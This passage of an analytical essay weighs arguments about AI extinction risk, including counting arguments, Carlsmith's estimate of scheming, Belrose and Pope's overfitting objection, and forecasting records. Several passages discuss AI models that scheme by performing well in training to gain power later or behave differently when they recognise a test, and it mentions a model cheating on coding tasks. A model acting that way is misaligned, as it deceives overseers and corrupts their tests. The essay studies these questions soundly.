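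Soares, MIRI's president, and Yudkowsky, its co-founder, make the same case in their book. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they say they didn't mean the book's title to express certainty. They compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. But they think extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than survival. To support that claim, they need an argument that leads from "nobody can tell what it will do" to "it will probably do something terrible".

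### The small-target argument

Yudkowsky and Soares give a short version of their argument in *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page on the site. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. The chances are not about even just because people could write as many stories in which this happens as stories in which it doesn't. The prediction is so specific that it will fail unless something powerful steers events towards it. They think the same of a future in which superintelligent AI is good for people, because such an AI could steer in many directions, most of them bad, and its builders have very little ability to choose among them.

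In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Builders who cannot read the system's mechanisms cannot tell which preference it has. Yudkowsky and Soares add that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people seek to donate to sperm and egg banks. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks it also tends to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares mentions that when ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI could not reduce the flattery by directly adjusting the model's internals.

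The whale example is persuasive partly because people know that no whale is purple and that nothing in whale biology favours a population of eight. Very specific outcomes can occur without anyone aiming at them if the underlying process favours them, as when water vapour freezes into six-sided crystals. And AI developers do aim at good behaviour, through the data they choose and the answers they reward. So the proportion of possible outcomes that are good matters less than how well training steers AI towards them.

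Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the small-target argument a mathematical form. A designer has preferences over outcomes, r\*, that are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises an approximation, r̂. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the approximation reveals about the real preferences. If the designer conveys those preferences in a message of k bits, then

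k ≥ I(r\*; r̂).

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. (Catastrophe here means a result below a threshold set between two baselines, the value of acting without any information and the much lower value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective. It need not mean extinction.)

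In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network with random weights will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random scoring of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring ones. Nobody understands the inner workings of either robot, but only the second is dangerous, because it is highly competent at pursuing the wrong objective. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable.

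Their theorem concerns an agent that maximises a fixed objective. They say it applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but mathematics cannot settle whether a trained network pursues an objective so consistently.

### From a count to a probability

A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. Suppose that many different goals would produce equally good scores in training, but only a tiny fraction of them are friendly, meaning that a powerful system with such a goal would leave people alive and in control. According to the argument, training will then almost certainly produce an unfriendly system.

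This step relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to tell apart get equal probability. Under that rule,

P(friendly) = F / N,

so if 10 goals out of 1,000 are friendly, the chance of a friendly system is 1%. But training may not treat the goals equally. If it makes each friendly goal w times as likely as each unfriendly one, then

P(friendly) = wF / (wF + N − F).

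The principle of indifference sets w at 1. In the same example, the chance of a friendly system rises to 91% if w is 1,000 and falls to 0.5% if w is one half. Counting goals can give F and N, but finding w requires knowledge of the training process.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, claims that MIRI's case has always been a counting argument. As evidence, Gyges cites a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, and a 2013 text about a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function". Gyges compares this with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. The protein that detects green light is about 96% similar to the one that detects red, so evolution did not have to assemble it from scratch. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and data that people produced.

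This is probably a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that training gives developers little control over a system's goals, not that developers pick minds at random. In other words, they think w is too small to make up for the count. That may be true, but the number of possible minds is not evidence for it.

### Bertrand's chord problem

Another difficulty is that "equal probability" can mean several things. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this in 1889 with a geometry problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. If a chord of the circle is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

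One method is to pick the chord's two ends at random on the circumference. If one corner of the triangle sits at the first end, the three corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to pick a radius, choose a random point along it, and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius at that point. Each side of the triangle lies r/2 from the centre, and a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer than that. Half of the points on the radius are close enough, so the probability is 1/2.

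Or one could pick a random point anywhere in the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a smaller circle of radius r/2 with the same centre. The smaller circle has an area of π(r/2)², a quarter of the whole, so the probability is 1/4.

None of these calculations contains a mistake. Each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and the question doesn't specify which to use, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone explains how the choice was made. If someone spun a pointer twice to pick the two ends, for example, the answer is 1/3.

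The same problem arises for AI systems. One could spread probability evenly over a network's possible behaviours, over its possible weight settings, or over the goals someone might write down in English, and friendly systems could make up a different share each time. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope point out that dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't" can give any event a probability of 50%. Belrose asked in a later comment how anyone had established a measure on the space of minds that was not totally arbitrary.

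Unlike Bertrand's question, the question about AI involves a sampling process. Developers start from random weights and run a particular training procedure on particular data, which makes some networks more probable than others. But nobody knows enough about this process to calculate the probability that it produces a friendly network.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope mainly targeted a counting argument about scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines roughly as performing well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas the goals that produce good training performance without scheming are much more specific. If developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that was aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than people, Carlsmith thought there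 was about a 25% chance that it would be a schemer.

To show what is wrong with this kind of reasoning, Belrose and Pope apply it to overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to give particular answers to new questions, whereas one that overfits can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the counting argument almost every network should overfit.

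Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments fit all 992 training problems. The share of those that would also get more than half of all new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. Working with logarithms puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

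Networks generalise under ordinary training even though they are capable of overfitting. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded some networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training in the same experiment reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

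Belrose and Pope conclude that the credence in scheming arising spontaneously should be very low, perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit the training data as equally likely. In the addition example, training favoured the functions that generalise by a factor of at least about 10^185,000,000, so the number of functions of each kind can be a very poor guide to which kind training produces. But a high w for addition does not imply a high w for friendly goals. Discrediting one argument for scheming also doesn't justify a credence of 0.1%, because the remaining evidence could support a much higher one.

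They briefly offer some evidence of the right kind. Scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning, which they think would be hard for networks to implement. It also seems to require a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. The first point is much weaker now that models reason at length before they answer. The second is still relevant, but nobody has used it to estimate a probability.

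### Counting something better than functions

Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. If programs are written as strings of 100 binary digits, a rule that takes 20 digits to specify leaves the other 80 free, so 2^80 strings carry it out. A rule that takes 90 digits leaves only 10 free, so 2^10 strings carry it out, about 10^21 times fewer. Anyone who counts strings should therefore expect a program to learn addition, which is simple, rather than an arbitrary list of a hundred million answers, so this version of the counting argument doesn't predict overfitting.

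Byrnes thinks the counting argument still predicts unfriendly goals. Specifying "pursue whatever goal is stored here" takes few digits, and the remaining digits can encode almost any goal. If the system is capable enough to scheme, every such goal is compatible with perfect training performance, because giving the right answers is the best way to protect the goal. He accepts that scheming takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it, and that we learn almost nothing from counting if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

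Belrose and Pope had anticipated part of this. Counting strings comes from an idealised theory of reasoning that nobody can run, and they say neural networks look nothing like it. They also doubt that training would produce a separate slot for a goal, with general-purpose machinery that could serve any goal placed in it. Such flexibility would require the network to keep information that is useless for the tasks it performs. On their view, an AI system learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a label people give to the resulting pattern of behaviour. Carlsmith answered that people sometimes act on an explicit goal, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there. AI systems that plan in this way would have goals in a strong enough sense for the worry to be coherent.

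A preference for simple solutions could also work against alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a model that acts intelligently in training will usually do so elsewhere, but that the same bias towards simplicity does less to carry over aligned behaviour. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), accurate human values may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that gives the right answer on most training examples could be simpler to learn. A model might learn such a shortcut even if only aligned behaviour would fit the data perfectly. Evidence that a system generalises successfully is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it generalises in the way people want.

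### Strict and hazy counting arguments

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the argument for scheming. In the strict version, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would not select it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but admits that it is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as good but reached a false conclusion.

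Carlsmith defended the hazy version with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a good deal of weight to the possibility that he chose a Chinese restaurant. Suppose they then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong about Bob's leisure, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food.

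Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting before anyone had tested it, and does not think that would have been unreasonable. The success of deep learning would count against scheming only if training favoured some property that schemers lack. That property can't be "behaving consistently in training and afterwards", because a schemer can pursue the same goal throughout.

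This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks the overfitting objection makes the chance of scheming negligible. But the restaurant example works because people choose restaurants in roughly comparable ways, and a city's restaurants partly reflect its residents' tastes. The list of possible AI goals has no such connection with what training produces. Carlsmith also warns that arguments from the number of goals can understate the selection pressure in training. So the hazy version is a reason to investigate scheming and give it some weight, but it cannot support the claim that scheming, let alone catastrophe, is the most likely result.

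### Whether every reasonable measure gives the same answer

Some defenders of the counting argument accept that there is no single correct way to assign probabilities to goals, but think this does not matter. One wrote in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that, on all measures that seem reasonable, an AI cares about things other than human values.

In an online exchange in May 2026, one participant similarly argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities unless someone builds very specific information into it. The other participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because it treats the many ways of assigning probabilities as equally credible and so has the same problem as the original argument. The critic added that, presumably, very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse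 would give it legs, yet legs evolved without great difficulty.

Friendly goals require specific information, as the defenders say, and the purpose of training is to supply such information. A working image classifier or a helpful chatbot would also be extremely rare on any neutral measure, as another participant in the earlier discussion pointed out, yet developers make them routinely. Training data contains a great deal of information about what people value, but nobody knows how much of it determines what a system pursues, rather than what it can talk about.

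An experiment published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022 shows that training can instil the wrong goal and that a little extra information may be enough to correct it. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When the coin appeared in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the program learned to collect it. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the program did not learn any of them.

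The repair worked because the researchers knew what had been ambiguous in the first set of levels. Developers of more capable systems may not know which features of their training data happen to coincide with what they want, and may have no safe way to separate the two.

### Activities that fail by default

Langosco has also defended pessimism without counting goals, in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is smarter than people. Langosco distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Modern flying succeeds by default, because an accident usually takes several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a misunderstanding on the radio and a skipped checklist. Writing a computer program fails by default, because a new program usually crashes the first time someone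 runs it, and after the programmer fixes one bug, a second is enough to crash it again. Langosco also puts doing something for the first time and defending a system against a competent adversary in the second group, and thinks that building AGI is both.

Langosco imagines an argument between Alice, who thinks catastrophe is likely, and Bob, who says she is overconfident because the future is hard to predict. Langosco thinks they may agree about how uncertain the future is but disagree about whether AGI succeeds or fails by default. If it fails by default, uncertainty makes matters worse. For example, if a company's head of computer security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure, it would not be reassuring to hear that this opinion might be wrong because nobody fully understands the system, since the security engineers' lack of understanding is itself a bad sign.

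Arithmetic supports part of this. If a project needs ten independent things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, it has about a 35% chance of success. A disaster that has to get past three independent checks, each of which fails 10% of the time, has a 0.1% chance of happening, as in the earlier example. If people understand the parts less well and lower their confidence in each from 90% to 70%, the project's chance of success falls to about 3%, and the chance of the disaster rises to 2.7%. Knowing less about the parts is bad news in both cases, as Langosco says. But the risk of a bad outcome is about 97% in the first case and below 3% in the second, and people can tell which case they are in only if they know how the parts fit together.

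A commenter on Langosco's post made much the same objection, saying that nobody can reach "default failure" without a model of what AI will be like. The usual model is that an accident produces a superintelligence with a random, unfriendly goal, which is what sceptics dispute. Langosco replied that the post did not claim that AI fails by default without a model, and agreed that its arguments alone should not convince a sceptic that catastrophe is likely.

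The comparisons rely on background knowledge too. A security engineer knows that attackers exist and that most complicated systems have turned out to have holes. An AI system is an adversary only if its aims conflict with those of its developers, which is part of what the argument has to establish. A program that fails on its first run normally stops working, and the untrained robot falls over. Catastrophe requires an unusual failure, in which a system works extremely well at the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that, although it would be no surprise if an AI system's goals were undesirable to some degree, an argument that AI will disempower humanity needs misalignment in a much stronger sense.

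A model can be useful without being detailed, though. Langosco recalls that people who in February 2020 gave a covid disaster a probability of about 90% were right, although they got many details wrong. They knew that an infection spreads rapidly if each patient infects more than one other person and nothing stops it, so they did not need to know how the virus worked inside a cell. A pessimist about AI could likewise be right without understanding any individual neuron, but would need to know something about training that predicts a bad outcome, as the rate of infection predicted the spread of covid.

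Optimists also need a model to justify their estimates. Bob's low estimate of the risk may come from the observation that past technologies have not wiped out humanity, but this supports his estimate only if AI is similar enough to those technologies.

### What the argument needs before it supports a number

The formula for w shows why counting goals settles so little. Suppose someone believes that friendly goals are one in 10^100 of the goals compatible with good training performance. They know that training favours friendly goals, but they think the factor is equally likely to be 10^50 or 10^150. The chance of a friendly system is practically zero with the first factor and practically one with the second, so their overall credence should be 50%. If they thought the larger factor only half as likely as the smaller, it would be 33%. Changing the count to one in 10^80 or one in 10^120 would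 make no difference, because their answer comes entirely from what they believe about training.

To make better-founded claims about w, researchers would need to know whether training produces lasting goals or mostly habits that depend on the situation. They would also need to know which goals training tends to select among those that score equally well, and whether those goals stay the same as the system becomes more capable. F also depends on how close a goal has to be to the intended one. It is much larger if a near miss leaves people alive and able to correct it than if every small error is fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares tend to think.

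Researchers can test some of this by training a model many times from different random starting weights and checking whether the copies behave alike in situations that the training data did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. If small models trained on the same data often behaved differently in new situations, that would support the small-target argument. If they reliably behaved alike, developers could study which changes to the data move them towards the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. Either result would show how often copies diverge among models that researchers can safely test. To apply it to a superintelligent system, researchers would also have to show that training has the same biases at that scale, and that a system able to recognise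 its situation would still reveal its goals in the tests.

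## Whether ignorance undercuts confident forecasts of catastrophe

If nobody knows which goals training tends to produce, it is hard to justify MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments step in. Some sceptics go further and think that forecasts of catastrophe deserve hardly any weight when people know so little, so concern about AI should fall. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because people who forecast good outcomes are just as ignorant of what training produces.

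### Radical agnosticism

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that people in Gutenberg's day did not foresee how printing would change the world, and that the first users of fossil fuels did not foresee their effects either. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the wars of religion and the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology imperfectly and are no good at predicting its later ones. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely.

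He also thinks thoughtful people become pessimistic because it is easier to destroy than to create. A story in which everything ends is therefore easy to tell, while a story in which society adapts has many parts that nobody can describe yet. He expects people to get gloomier the longer they reason about an unknown future.

Suppose he is right that people would think up persuasive stories of AI catastrophe whether or not the danger was real. Say the chance of such a story is 90% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. Someone who starts with a credence of 20% and then hears the story should move to

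(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%.

The story is almost worthless as evidence. But ignoring it only returns this person to their original estimate of 20%, and Cowen's explanation does not show that this estimate was too high. Stories of destruction are also easy to tell partly because destruction is easy to bring about, so the ease of telling them is slight evidence of danger.

Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is itself a forecast about the later effects of a radical technology. But his case for going ahead relies more on the claim that the calm most Americans have known all their lives is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers in effect that nobody can stay on the ground. This argument is about what to do, and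 would be much the same whether the probability of catastrophe were 2% or 20%. He also supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will turn out fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. Alexander's example is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect from it, but few people would find that reassuring. He then looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and found three candidates, but he thought none of them worked.

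According to the programme notes Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI "need to make a more convincing case". He does not quite claim that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it, though he might be read that way. Against that view, Alexander recalls that early in the covid pandemic doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, although nobody had yet done a study, and some then opposed precautions. When there is no proof either way, he says, people have to make their best guess. He also wants Cowen to be more specific, since Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without indicating whether he means 1% or 33%.

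Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of very many possible futures, so its probability must be small. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, traders seeking uranium, or long dead. By this reasoning, if there are a hundred such possibilities, the chance that they kill everyone is 1%, and listing another hundred would halve it. Alexander objects that nobody has made sure the possibilities are equally specific or equally likely. On this reading, Cowen's argument applies the principle of indifference to futures and is no better than a pessimist's argument that applies it to possible goals.

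Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. The same person knows nothing about whether bloxors are both greeblic and heavy, so the rule gives that statement 50% too. But both probabilities can be 50% only if every greeblic bloxor is certain to be heavy. In any case, people know a good deal that bears on AI. Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he attributed that figure to having thought about the question a lot.

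The last and most serious candidate is that the base rate is very low, because hardly anything has ever come close to killing all of humanity. On this view, raising the estimate much above that rate would take a strong argument, and nobody can have one when so much is uncertain. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on which past cases are counted. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier species disappeared each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

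Both lists are weak evidence. Some of the earlier species may have gradually turned into their successors rather than died out, and no past invention could make plans. The list of inventions would also contain no human extinctions even if the danger had been considerable, because nobody would have survived one to compile the list. By the statistical rule of three, a hundred inventions without an extinction rule out only rates above about 3% per invention. Getting a much lower figure would require adding minor inventions such as the zip and the stapler, which are even less like AI.

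### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue more carefully than Cowen. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and see only a few ways. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. Astronomers estimating asteroid risk have both records and a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often larger ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

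Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for AI extinction. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but some events have closer precedents than others. When people feared that Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. Extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened. In their view, the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can still offer a personal estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

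No list of past cases seems able to yield a probability of extinction, but a forecaster can still use different cases for different parts of the question. The history of software reliability bears on how often a thoroughly tested system fails in use, and the record of chemical plants or banks might show how often companies ignore warnings under competitive pressure. These frequencies would not be enough to produce a forecast, but they could show that some estimates are implausible.

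A reader of their essay objected that forecasts of AI risk depend on assumptions about what people will do. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth can be defined without considering how people might respond, but AI poses no risk without human activity, so a forecaster has to assume some level of safety effort. Developers make some of that effort anyway because customers want systems that follow instructions. Two people could agree on every technical question and still give very different probabilities because one of them expects governments to act. MIRI states what its figure assumes about governments, but many forecasters publish estimates without doing so.

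Narayanan and Kapoor are not always agnostic either. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and another reader asked how they could know this if such risks are so hard to estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted policies that would also help if the risk is high, which is a natural request if nobody can tell how high it is. But their main point is about what can justify governments in imposing burdensome policies, and they could be right about that even if the risk is not small.

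### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to put numbers on these risks, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, who spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

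| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate, and few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found hardly any quantitative models in the participants' written reasons. One worry was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A more hopeful thought was that it might look for resources in space instead. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

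Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters cannot justify their estimates for rare events, their track records cannot show whom to trust either. They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so G overestimates every risk below 1%. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point.

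The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If ε is G's minimum, F's average advantage per event on this score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 when ε is 1%. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of about

√(0.1 / N).

For this to be as small as F's advantage, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and result, gives F an even smaller advantage, of the order of ε³, so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks.

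These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Looking only at rare events takes far fewer. If G gives a probability of 1% to 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, and 0 out of 300 is just enough to reject 1% as the true rate. So a habit of greatly exaggerating rare risks can be detected where there are hundreds of comparable questions with known answers. Human extinction isn't such a case, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds there for a simpler reason than the one they calculate.

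### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the organisers, covers 38 of the 172 questions. Four asked about results that AI systems later achieved. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

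Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended existing trends. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if one had to trust anybody's figures, it should be the superforecasters', but that advice looks weaker now, at least for AI.

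Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the very hard problems in the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Even that summer, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.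 He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, although some experts he consulted doubt that there is a problem.

Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario many people had considered extreme. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

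The record supports Cowen's view that people are bad at forecasting radical technologies. But it offers little comfort, because most of the errors were underestimates of how capable AI would become.

It would be a mistake to infer that the people with the highest estimates of catastrophe were right as well. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given very powerful AI).

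Suppose, using invented figures, that a superforecaster sees a 20% chance that very powerful AI will arrive and a 2% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does, which gives an overall risk of 0.4%. An expert puts the same chances at 50% and 6%, which gives 3%. If both become practically certain that such AI will arrive, their overall estimates rise to 2% and 6%. The expert's estimate is then 3 times the superforecaster's, down from 7.5 times, although the gap in percentage points widens. But scores on mathematics and coding tests cannot establish whether the chance of catastrophe once such AI arrives is 2%, 6% or 60%. Faster progress might raise that chance by leaving less time for safety research, or lower it by providing AI systems that help with the research.

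In tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so weighting their estimates by accuracy would favour neither the optimists nor the pessimists.

Critics have also examined the records of individual pessimists. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel says that reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists gave him the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. This is a reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's degree of confidence on trust, but it does not show that his arguments are unsound, just as a bad forecast about FrontierMath does not refute anyone's reasons for thinking that AI will be safe.

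### Theories that fit every observation

Evidence from existing AI systems might settle the matter if forecasters' records can't. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI systems trained by present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are strong enough. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two have framed this theory so that such evidence can't count against it. They would accept a test on systems weaker than a hostile superintelligence, but they think the theory predicts nothing definite about those systems. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what goes on inside it, because the company trained it to talk that way.

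Barnett and colleagues say that reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody takes this suspicion seriously without specific evidence.

The example is less helpful than it looks. People trust the cookies because coworkers have brought in a great many and hardly ever poisoned anyone, and because people know from experience what other people are like. The poisoning theory starts with a tiny probability because there is an excellent reference class for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks such a reference class.

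The complaint about testability is stronger. If an observation is equally likely whether a theory is true or false, it should not change anyone's credence in the theory. And if one result would raise that credence, the opposite result has to lower it. Suppose someone gives the alien-preferences theory 50% and thinks a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise their credence to 60%, and not seeing it should lower their credence to 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares count some observations in their favour, including a model that cheated on coding tasks and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", so they have to count good behaviour against their theory, at least slightly.

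Barnett and colleagues answer that these examples are human rather than alien, since Hitler was a person and people cheat. But almost any bad behaviour has a human precedent, so their "human drives" theory could also explain nearly everything. They have a stronger argument when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models that are so easy to keep friendly, and explained them only afterwards.

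One reader replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That may be so, and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is hard to test, but researchers can still test its premises. They can check whether training produces lasting goals, and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

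Even if nobody could test a theory, that would not make it improbable. It would keep whatever probability it had before anyone looked at the evidence. Barnett and colleagues' objection therefore counts against the claim that observation has confirmed the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

### Predictable outcomes with unpredictable paths

Yudkowsky has long responded to the claim that nobody can foresee an AI catastrophe by arguing that people can sometimes predict where a process will end without being able to predict any of the steps. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's book with Soares that calls such predictions "easy calls". For example, people can't predict which numbers a lottery will draw, but they can predict that someone who buys one ticket will not win. They can also predict that an ice cube will melt in hot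 water, even though they can't trace its molecules.

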